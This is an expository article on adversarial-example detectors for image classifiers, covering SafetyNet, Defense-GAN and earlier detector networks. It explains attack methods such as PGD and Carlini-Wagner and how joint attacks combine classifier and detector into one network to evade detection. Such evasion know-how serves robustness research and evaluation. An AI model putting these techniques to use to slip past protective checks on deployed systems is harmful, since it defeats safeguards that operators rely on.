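# Defense-GAN and SafetyNet: how adversarial-example detectors work with classifiers, and how attacks on the pair are tested

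## Adversarial examples, detectors and what counts as a successful attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return one label, such as "truck" or "airplane", from a fixed list. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel value in a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, which made GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, give a different label.

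A detector is an added component that accepts an input or rejects it as adversarial. SafetyNet (2017) attaches one to an image classifier and rejects images that produce unfamiliar activations inside the network. Defense-GAN (2018) rebuilds each image with a generative model and classifies the rebuilt version; it can also reject an image that differs too much from its rebuilt version. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the altered image and the detector accepts that same image. Published figures often measure only one of these conditions, which makes them easy to misread.

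### How much the attacker may change

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance and that the classifier labels incorrectly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may put between x and x′.

Most papers measure the change to an image with one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A common ℓ∞ budget, or maximum allowed distance, is 8/255, about 0.031. Changing every number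 by that amount gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a smaller ℓ2 distance of 1, but an ℓ∞ distance about thirty times the budget. A defence that holds under one budget can therefore fail under the other. Papers also scale distances differently. Athalye and colleagues normalise ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels, so their ℓ2 budget of 0.005 is not comparable with the figures above.

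Neither distance tracks human perception well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this kind of budget a highly limited model of real threats, but they defend its use because a system that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a less restricted one.

### How the attacker finds the change

Using gradients is a much better way to attack a network with thousands of inputs than trying random changes. The loss measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the image gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

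The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss and y is the true label. The attack moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. To explain why such a small change is enough, they start from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, that is about 96m, although no input moves by more than about 3 percent of its range. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

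Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times with a smaller step size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π is projection, which moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget if a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better. Their evidence comes from the networks they tried and may not apply to a defence that distorts its gradients.

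A third method searches for the smallest change that works instead of spending a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, choose a target label t and minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(A − T, −κ)

T is the network's logit (raw score) for the target label, and A is the highest logit among all the other labels. The first term keeps the image close to the original, and the second falls as T rises relative to A. The constant c, which the attacker finds by binary search, sets the balance between them. The confidence parameter κ sets how far T can lead A before the second term stops falling. At κ = 0, it stops once the target label is barely ahead. Examples made with a larger κ usually need a larger change to the image, but they are more likely to fool a second network that the attacker has never examined.

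When someone claims to have stopped an attack, it matters which attack method they tested. The fast gradient sign method is fast but produces weaker attacks, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only test.

### Three responses

A defender can try to classify the altered image correctly. The best-known method is adversarial training, in which the defender uses an attack such as PGD to generate altered images during training and teaches the network their correct labels. With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached 89 percent accuracy against their strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46 percent on CIFAR-10.

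Purification changes the input to try to remove the perturbation, then classifies the result. If f is the classifier and g is the purifying step, the whole system computes f(g(x)). Defense-GAN is a purification defense with an option to reject inputs.

The remaining response, which SafetyNet uses, is to reject the image without labeling it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes how researchers turned to detectors in response to the difficulty of classifying adversarial examples correctly.

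### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows every parameter of the system and can compute its gradients. A grey-box attacker sees some internal outputs, such as a detector's scores. A black-box attacker sees only the final decisions. Authors use these terms inconsistently. Carlini and colleagues count seeing the predicted probabilities as one degree of black-box access, and other authors let a "black-box" attacker know the network's architecture. Athalye and colleagues list what an attacker might know rather than define the terms again. Their list covers the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness at test time, and whether the attacker can query the system and see logits or just the top label.

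An attacker without gradients can, for example, train a substitute model to imitate the target, attack the substitute with full access, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. It also works against some defences that mask gradients, meaning that their gradients are missing or misleading but adversarial examples still exist.

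An attacker may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three attackers: one who is unaware of the detector, one who knows how it was trained but not its parameters, and one who knows it completely. The third can mount an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. An evaluation that uses only the first attacker doesn't test the defence against people who know about the detector.

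### Counting successes

An altered image submitted by an attacker can have four outcomes. For a purifying system, the label is the one the classifier gives after purification. The last two columns of the table show two ways 100 attacked images might divide among these outcomes.

| Label | Detector's decision | Result | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | Undetected error: the attack succeeds | 20 | 60 |
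| Wrong | Rejects | The detector stops the attack | 40 | 0 |
| Right | Accepts | The system answers correctly | 40 | 0 |
| Right | Rejects | The system gives no answer | 0 | 40 |

An attack succeeds only in the first row, where the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector accepts the image, and only if that image is also close enough to the original to be within the perturbation budget. An image that passes the detector but is still labelled correctly does no harm. *GAT*, a 2019 paper on detector training, includes one attack on the classifier alone, one on the detectors alone and one on the combination. SafetyNet's designers call an attack on the classifier alone Type I and an attack on both parts Type II.

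In both cases in the table, 60 of the 100 images fool the classifier and 60 pass the detector. A paper that reported only those two rates would describe the cases identically, yet the attacker succeeds with 20 images in Case A and 60 in Case B. These are the smallest and largest overlaps possible. The two groups total 120 but there are only 100 images, so at least 20 images must be in both, and the overlap cannot exceed 60. In general, if a of N images fool the classifier and b pass the detector, the number of undetected errors lies between a + b − N (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. Multiplying the two rates, which would give 36 images here, is justified only if fooling the classifier and passing the detector are independent, and an adaptive attacker tries to make them dependent by searching for images that do both.

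An attack on a classifier and detector together should be measured by the share of images that both fool the classifier and get past the detector. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) call this share the undetected rate in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. Their detector rebuilds an image from the classifier's internal representation and rejects it if the result is too far from the original. On MNIST, an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack (one that accepts any wrong label) fooled all three of their networks on 100 percent of images, but the undetected rates were 19, 28 and 63 percent.

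An attack that fools the classifier less often can still produce more undetected errors. Ordinary PGD aimed at a chosen wrong label fooled Qin and colleagues' capsule network, an unconventional architecture, on 86 percent of MNIST images, and the detector caught every success. They then modified PGD to seek a small reconstruction error as well. This version fooled the classifier on only 50.7 percent of images, but errors on 33.7 percent of all images went undetected.

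Papers also use different denominators when they report attack success. Qin and colleagues divide by all attacked images. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports a bypass rate, which is the share of images fooling the classifier that also pass the detector. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 80 of 100 images, and 57 percent of those 80 pass the detector. The bypass rate is 57 percent, but undetected errors make up about 46 percent of all attacked images.

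When a tester runs several attacks, averaging their success rates understates the danger, since an attacker needs only one of them to work. If two attacks each produce undetected errors on 30 of 100 images, together they may defeat the system on anywhere from 30 to 60 images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image. *MEAD* (2022), an evaluation method for detectors, follows the same rule. It discards altered images that fail to fool the classifier, then counts the original image as undetected if the detector misses even one of the rest.

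The number of images on which an attack succeeds is a lower bound on the number on which a better attack could succeed, so a low count may mean a good defence or a bad attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a modified classifier for which an undetected adversarial example certainly exists, which a competent attack should find. A weak attack might pass this test while ignoring the detector, so in a second test the attack must instead find an adversarial example that the detector rejects.

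### False positives

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) defines a system as robust on an image only if it labels the clean original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the perturbation budget. Rejecting the clean original counts as an error, so the definition excludes a useless detector that avoids undetected errors by rejecting every image.

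Detectors can wrongly reject clean inputs, and this error is usually measured by the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs rejected. Most detectors compute a score for each image and reject those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can catch more attacks, but it also rejects more clean images. Qin and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean images, which fixes the false-positive rate at 5 percent, and note that the best setting depends on how likely an attack is.

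If 100 of the 10,000 images a system receives are adversarial, a detector that catches 90 percent of attacks and has a 5 percent false-positive rate rejects 90 adversarial images and 495 clean ones, so roughly 85 percent of its alarms are false. A detector that catches the same share of attacks with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate rejects 90 adversarial images and about 10 clean ones. This difference is hard to see on a test set with 5,000 images of each kind, where about 95 percent of the first detector's alarms are correct. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses an evenly divided test set, with a threshold chosen for 2 percent false positives, so its precision figures do not apply where attacks are rare.

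Overall accuracy is no better as a summary. On 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, a detector that catches 20 attacks with no false positives is 60 percent accurate, and so is one that catches 90 attacks but rejects 70 clean images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1 percent false positives, and preferably the whole curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. Two early detectors they tested on CIFAR-10 reached 70 percent detection only by rejecting 40 percent of clean images.

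Two detectors from November 2026 show how much a detection score depends on the test. Wan and Yang (2026) report in *VoteAlign* that their detector caught 99.97 percent of successful PGD attacks and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, a second network that checks the classifier's label, caught 39 percent of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5 percent false-positive rate and 22 percent at a 1 percent rate. At the 5 percent rate, it caught 2.7 percent of successful Carlini-Wagner-style ℓ2 attacks, a type absent from its training, so it rejected these adversarial images less often than clean ones.

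VoteAlign's 99.97 percent does not show that it is the better detector. Its attackers optimised against the classifier alone, with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, whereas Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attackers worked against the classifier and detector together, with a budget of 8/255 for PGD. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attackers, such as the one VoteAlign faced, to be "of very limited utility". It is unknown how far the figure would fall if the attacker also optimised against VoteAlign's scores.

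## Early detector networks and the joint attack that defeated them

In 2017 several research groups trained neural networks to recognise adversarial images. Three of their designs differ mainly in the detector's location. One builds it into the classifier as an extra label, one runs it beside the classifier as a separate network, and one attaches it to the classifier's hidden layers. All three worked well in their designers' first tests. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector as if they were one network, and found that the detectors added little protection.

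### Three trained detectors

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues argue that adversarial images must follow a different statistical distribution from the training images, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. A network should therefore be able to learn the difference. They train an ordinary classifier with N labels and attack it to produce adversarial images. Then they train a new network on the clean images with their usual labels and on the adversarial images with an extra label, N + 1. The system rejects any image that gets label N + 1.

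On MNIST, the new network flagged 99.9 percent of fast gradient sign images at ε = 0.3. It flagged 84 percent of images from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels one after another. It also wrongly flagged about 0.5 percent of clean images. Grosse and colleagues computed these attacks with full access to the defended network, but the attacks were weak. The fast gradient sign method pushes an image away from its true label without trying to avoid label N + 1. Detection also depended on the attack used in training. After training on fast gradient sign images alone, the detector caught fewer than 10 percent of JSMA images.

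Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to sort images into clean and adversarial. This detector was over 99 percent accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. In a "second-round" attack, they altered the adversarial images again, this time using the detector's gradients, and the detector still caught all of them. The attack did not search for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector.

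Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 0.03 caught 99.97 percent of adversarial images made with that budget, but only 0.3 percent of those made with a budget of 0.01. An attacker could evade the detector with a smaller change, as long as the change still fooled the classifier.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the hidden layers of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. They froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. The detector usually worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the classifier has extracted some abstract features but still keeps the image's full spatial resolution. It was more than 80 percent accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below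 30 percent. Half the test images were adversarial, so guessing would score 50 percent.

They also tested an attacker who uses both networks' gradients at once:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α[(1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓJ_cls) + σ · sign(∇ₓJ_det)])

J_cls is the classifier's loss on the true label. J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial", so raising it makes the image look clean to the detector. Clip keeps the image within the budget, α is the step size, and σ is the detector's weight. If both gradients have the same sign for a pixel value, it moves by the full α. If the signs differ and σ is below 0.5, it moves in the classifier's direction by α(1 − 2σ), which is 40 percent of a full step at σ = 0.3.

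Slowing the change to those pixels was enough to defeat both networks. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a budget of 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy below 30 percent and left the detector little better than guessing. Metzen and colleagues responded by training the detector against fresh joint attacks with random values of σ. The detector's accuracy then stayed above 70 percent for every σ they tested.

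### Attackers who do not know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including these three. They first considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector. They trained Grosse's and Gong's detectors on adversarial MNIST images made with Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which is stronger than the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. Grosse's detector caught 98.5 percent of new adversarial images and labeled half of the rest correctly, so about 0.75 percent were misclassified without being detected. Gong's detector caught 98 percent.

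These two detectors were unreliable on CIFAR-10 even before anyone tried to evade them. They had to reject 40 percent of clean images to detect 70 percent of adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner write that neither design claimed to be robust on CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues had reported near-perfect results there against gradient-sign attacks. Metzen's detector had a similar problem. It caught 99 percent of images from simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner managed to train caught 81 percent of images from their attack, with 28 percent false positives.

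### Joining the two networks

An attacker who knows Grosse's detector can use the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, because the system is already one network with N + 1 labels. The attacker aims for any wrong label among the first N. An image that gets one of those labels has also avoided rejection.

Gong's and Metzen's detectors produce a separate score. To attack them, Carlini and Wagner define a function G that turns the two networks into one with N + 1 labels. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for label i, M the largest of these logits, and Z_D(x) the detector's score, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. Then

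G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N

G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · M

The extra logit exceeds the largest class logit by

(Z_D + 1) · M − M = Z_D · M

If M is positive, this difference has the same sign as Z_D. The extra label therefore has the highest score when the detector rejects the image, and the classifier's choice has the highest score when the detector accepts it.

Suppose a classifier with two labels gives logits 5 and 3. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra logit is 1.5 × 5 = 7.5. This is the largest of the three, so G rejects the image. If the score is −0.4, the extra logit is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so G returns the first label.

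The construction fails if the largest class logit is negative. With class logits of −2 and −4 and a detector score of 0.5, the extra logit is 1.5 × −2 = −3, which is below −2, so G accepts an image that the detector rejects. With a score of −0.4, the extra logit is −1.2, which is above −2, so G rejects an image that the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner do not mention that the largest logit must be positive, but an attacker can make it positive by adding a large enough constant to every class logit, which changes neither the classifier's label nor its probabilities.

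The attacker can now put G's logits into the Carlini-Wagner loss, max(A − T, −κ). T is still the target label's logit, but A is now the highest of all the other logits, including the extra one. Suppose the attacker wants the second label in the example above, so T = 3. When the detector's score is 0.5, A is the extra logit, 7.5, and the loss is 4.5. Lowering the detector's score reduces this loss, so the gradient includes the detector's gradient. When the score is −0.4, A is the classifier's highest logit, 5, and the loss is 2. The gradient then comes from the classifier alone until the extra logit is the highest again.

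Once the target label has the highest class logit, M equals T and the extra logit exceeds T by Z_D · T. For κ = 0 and a positive T, the loss therefore reaches zero only when the classifier gives the target label and the detector does not reject the image. With a larger κ, Z_D must be at most −κ/T, so the image must also pass the detector by a margin.

### How much the detectors helped

Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. This attacker succeeded on every image against the detectors of Grosse and Gong and "completely" defeated Metzen's. Because the attack has no fixed perturbation budget, a 100 percent success rate is a poor measure of how well a detector works. A useful detector would force the attacker to change images much more. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance between the original and adversarial images.

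| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

A distance of 2.05 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes each pixel by about 7 percent of its range, and a distance of 2.31 changes each by about 8 percent. Metzen's detector caused the largest relative increase, but a distance of 0.227 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each 8-bit pixel value by only about one step. People could not tell these images from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the detectors of Grosse and Gong raised the distance by less than 5 percent.

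Carlini and Wagner report no test of the strongest version of Metzen's detector, which was trained against joint attacks. They trained Metzen's detector the same way as Gong's, on adversarial images prepared in advance. Metzen and colleagues found that the strongest version was 70 percent accurate, but they tested it with their own attack, which may be weaker than one based on G.

Carlini and Wagner simulated an attacker who knows only how the defender trained the detector. They split the MNIST training data in half, trained one copy of Grosse's system on each half, attacked the first copy and tried the resulting images on the second. The attack succeeded 98 percent of the time at a mean distance of 5.3, compared with 98 percent at 5.1 against ordinary classifiers trained on the same split. Not knowing the parameters meant the attacker had to change the images much more, but the detector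 increased the mean distance by only 4 percent.

In the test of Metzen's detector, the attacker knew the classifier and had to guess only the detector. Adversarial images made for one copy of the detector fooled a second copy 84 percent of the time. With a larger κ, that rose to 98 percent, but the images had 28 percent more distortion. Keeping the detector's parameters secret therefore offered little protection.

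### Why the scale of the loss matters

Many loss functions could express "fool the classifier and pass the detector", but gradient descent works poorly on some of them. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the distance term pulls the image back towards the original with strength 2‖x′ − x‖, while the loss ℓ pushes it towards the attacker's goal with strength c‖∇ℓ‖. The image stops moving when the two balance. If the gradient of ℓ changes greatly along the way, no single value of c works throughout.

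This happens when the loss uses probabilities. In a classifier with two labels, a target label that trails by 10 logits has a probability of about 0.000045, and raising its logit slightly raises the probability by only about 0.000045 times that increase. When the labels are tied, the same change has about 5,500 times as much effect. A value of c suited to the tie therefore barely moves the image at the start, while one large enough for the start changes it far too much near the tie. A loss based on the difference between logits avoids this because a given change in the logits always has the same effect on it. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends logits because they mostly vary linearly, while other losses can vary exponentially.

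Carlini and Wagner built G from logits so that it would be "mostly linear". They also attacked a detector by Feinman and colleagues that runs the classifier many times with different neurons randomly switched off, a technique called dropout, and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. They first used this variation as the detector's score in G, but the attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the adversarial images. Because the variation was computed from probabilities rather than logits, no value of c worked well.

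They then stopped using G for this detector. They sampled several fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and minimized the sum of the copies' ordinary logit losses so that every copy would choose the target label. When the copies agree, their outputs vary little and the detector accepts the image. This attack had a 98 percent success rate. The first attempt alone would have made the detector seem far more resistant to adaptive attacks than it was.

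Dropout forced the attack to make larger changes to the images. The mean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken.

### Other detectors and combinations

None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. Carlini and Wagner found that five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Detectors that used a second neural network, as Grosse, Gong and Metzen had done, were the least effective.

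Some of the apparent differences between clean and adversarial images came from the dataset. One detector used principal component analysis, which describes images by their main patterns of variation. It found a clear difference on MNIST because pixels at the edge of MNIST digits are almost always black, and typical attacks brighten them slightly. It found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. Another detector, by Feinman and colleagues, compared the classifier's last hidden layer values for an image with those for training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80 percent of adversarial images looked more normal by this measure than the originals did.

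Combining detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined Gong's detector, Metzen's detector and this hidden-layer comparison, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The attacker only has to replace Z_D in G with the highest of the three scores. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 distance needed for a successful attack rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still imperceptible.

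Warren He and colleagues suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, so they attacked each one separately and tested the resulting images on the other two. Of the images made to evade Gong's detector, 43 percent also evaded Metzen's and 96 percent evaded the hidden-layer comparison. Images made to evade the hidden-layer comparison evaded the other two only about 20 percent of the time. An attacker who optimises against all three detectors at once does not need to rely on this overlap.

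Carlini (2017) summarised the lesson on a conference slide as "Minimize over the full defense". If a detector has smooth gradients, an attacker can use the same gradient descent to fool both it and the classifier. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) likewise argued that Metzen's detector was easy to attack because its gradients were "quite well behaved", and they set out to build a detector whose gradients would be of little use to an attacker.

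## SafetyNet: a detector designed to hide its gradients

SafetyNet's detector reads the late hidden layers of an ordinary image classifier. Lu and colleagues designed it to leave almost no gradient for an attack on both the classifier and the detector to use. The detector rounds the activations to a few fixed levels, then compares the result with stored examples using a function that is nearly flat unless the match is close. Athalye and colleagues later used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design.

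### From activations to a decision

Many units in image classifiers are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. SafetyNet takes its input from the ReLUs near the end of the classifier. Lu and colleagues attached the detector to a late layer of a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, they attached it to fc7, the last hidden layer of VGG19.

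The detector first turns the layer's outputs into a code. With one threshold, each ReLU contributes a 0 or a 1, and with three thresholds it contributes one of four levels. Suppose four ReLUs output 0, 0.4, 2.3 and 5.1. A single threshold at 1 gives the code 0011, and raising 2.3 to 2.4 doesn't change it. The gradient of the code is zero except at the threshold, where the code jumps, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find which small changes would help.

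A support vector machine, or SVM, then classifies the code as natural or adversarial. This standard method keeps some of its training examples and scores a new input by its similarity to them:

f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here c is the new code, the cᵢ are the stored codes, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on whether a stored code came from a natural or an adversarial image. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. The system accepts or rejects the image based on the sign of f(c). The exponential is a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which equals 1 when two codes are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls.

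For binary codes, ‖c − cᵢ‖² is the number of places in which the codes differ. If they differ in 20 places, the kernel is exp(−20/2), or about 0.00005, at σ = 1 and exp(−20/18), or about 0.33, at σ = 3. An attacker cares more about the slope. If the code could vary smoothly, moving one of those 20 places towards a match would raise the kernel at a rate equal to its value divided by σ², which is about 800 times as large at σ = 3 as at σ = 1. Since fc7 has 4,096 units, codes can differ in many more than 20 places. With 250 differences and σ = 1, the kernel is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

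Lu and colleagues give no value for σ, so it is unclear how flat their detector was. A very small σ would also have a drawback for the defender. When a code is far from every stored example, all the kernels are close to zero and f(c) is close to b, so the detector would classify all such codes the same way. If b were positive, it would accept them all.

Small kernel values alone would not stop a careful attacker, who could use the kernel's logarithm instead. The logarithm, −‖c − cᵢ‖²/(2σ²), has a usable slope at any distance, just as logits do where probabilities are nearly flat. The rounding step is a bigger obstacle because it makes the gradient exactly zero, and rescaling zero gives no direction to follow.

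### Why adversarial images might look unfamiliar

SafetyNet depends on the hypothesis that adversarial images work by producing activation patterns in late ReLUs that natural images do not. If this is right, a detector trained on one attack should also catch others. The hypothesis would also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since an image that produces unfamiliar patterns in one network might do so in another.

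To explain where these patterns come from, Lu and colleagues begin with how a ReLU network divides the space of possible images into small regions, or cells. Within each cell, every ReLU stays either on or off, so the network's output changes linearly. They expect the number of cells to grow exponentially with the number of input values, which would leave almost all cells without a training image. Training does little to control the network's output in these empty cells.

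SafetyNet proposes that some groups of these cells, called p-domains, produce unusually large activations. Natural images almost never fall in a p-domain, so a network can have many p-domains and still do well on ordinary test images. But an attacker can push an image into one and use the large activations to change its label. The image crosses many cell boundaries on the way, and a ReLU turns on or off at each crossing, which would create the odd activation pattern that the detector looks for.

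Lu and colleagues show how ReLUs could form such a region. Writing R for a ReLU, they combine three of them into a triangular bump:

φ(x) = [R(x − s + ε) − 2R(x − s) + R(x − s − ε)] / ε

The bump reaches 1 at x = s and is zero at a distance of ε or more from s. For n inputs, the network adds up their bumps, subtracts n − 1, and applies another ReLU. With two inputs, bumps of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5, while bumps of 0.4 and 0.5 give zero. The output is positive only where all the inputs are close to their centres, which can be a tiny part of the input space.

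This construction proves p-domains are possible, but Lu and colleagues did not look for them in trained networks. They suggest that training creates p-domains when its noisy steps overshoot, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, doesn't fully correct the overshoot.

There was already evidence that an adversarial image need not produce an unfamiliar pattern. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and a natural "guide" image g from another category. They then searched for a slightly altered source image x′ whose activations matched the guide's:

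minimise ‖h(x′) − h(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ

Here h gives the activations at a chosen hidden layer. One test used 100 random pairs of source and guide images and layer fc7 of the CaffeNet network, with no pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier gave 95 of the altered images the guide's label and none the source's. In a similar test, 71 percent of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as their guides among the training images' fc7 activations. The altered images' activations also resembled those of natural images on two other statistical measures.

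The hypothesis therefore cannot hold for all adversarial images, though it may hold for attacks that aim only to change the label. Sabour and colleagues' images would not necessarily get past SafetyNet, because two sets of activations can be close and still fall on opposite sides of many thresholds. But their experiment shows that gradient-based search can bring an image's activations close to those of a natural image from another category, which is a natural first step towards matching that image's code. Internal activations remain a popular basis for detectors, and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes one based on inconsistencies between layers.

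### Is matching a code a hard search?

An attacker could avoid the SVM's gradients by searching for an adversarial image with the same code as a natural image. Lu and colleagues sketch an argument that this search is "extremely difficult". Suppose a unit's output is the sum of two bumps of half-width 0.25, centred at x = 0 and x = 1, and the detector records a 1 when the output exceeds 0.5. The code is then 1 only if x is within 0.125 of either centre, so the acceptable inputs form two separate intervals. Halfway between them, at x = 0.5, both bumps are flat, so the gradient is zero and does not point towards either interval.

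The set of acceptable inputs can be disconnected, and so not convex, but Lu and colleagues are wrong to infer from this that the search is intractable. Ordinary attacks on undefended classifiers are also non-convex searches, and they usually succeed. In the example, an attacker who starts at x = 0.2 can follow the slope of the first bump without crossing the gap. The real task is also easier than the one in the sketch, because the SVM accepts many codes and the attacker needs only one.

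*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves that a closely related search is NP-complete, but the result applies equally to classifiers with no detector. The problem is to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies others. Finding an adversarial example is a problem of this kind, because an ℓ∞ budget is a set of linear constraints on the input, and a wrong label scoring higher than the right one is a linear constraint on the output.

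Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. It remains NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If the attacker knew which ones would be on, each would reduce to linear constraints, and linear programming could find a suitable input in polynomial time. But l ReLUs have 2ˡ possible on-off patterns. Sälzer and Lange also allow units that pass on their input unchanged. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) extends the result to networks with only ReLUs before the last layer by replacing each such unit with two ReLUs, since z = R(z) − R(−z).

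NP-completeness describes the hardest instances of a problem, and typical instances may be much easier. Attackers regularly find adversarial examples for undefended networks, even though the same theorem applies to that search. Showing that SafetyNet is secure would require an argument that the search is hard for typical images.

An argument of that kind is possible for at least one artificial task. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) attach a digital signature to every input, a short string that only someone with a secret key can feasibly produce but anyone can check with a public key. Their system rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the signed content must therefore forge a new signature, and doing that in reasonable time would break a standard cryptographic assumption. An attacker with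 unlimited time could try every possible signature.

Garg and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a system is more robust against time-limited attackers than against unlimited ones, then some problems in NP must be hard on average. They leave open whether image classifiers could get this kind of protection. Lu and colleagues do not tie SafetyNet's search to any problem that researchers believe is hard on average. They say the ideal successor to SafetyNet would force the attacker into a discrete search that "does not naturally admit smoothing". SafetyNet does admit smoothing, which they use in their own Type II attacks.

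### Type I attacks

Lu and colleagues first tested attacks that ignored the detector. When they trained and tested on the same attack, SafetyNet did about as well as an older detector, the subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues. When they trained both detectors on an iterative ℓ∞ attack and tested them on other attacks, SafetyNet lost less accuracy. They think this is because rounding removes subtle details that have little to do with whether an image is adversarial.

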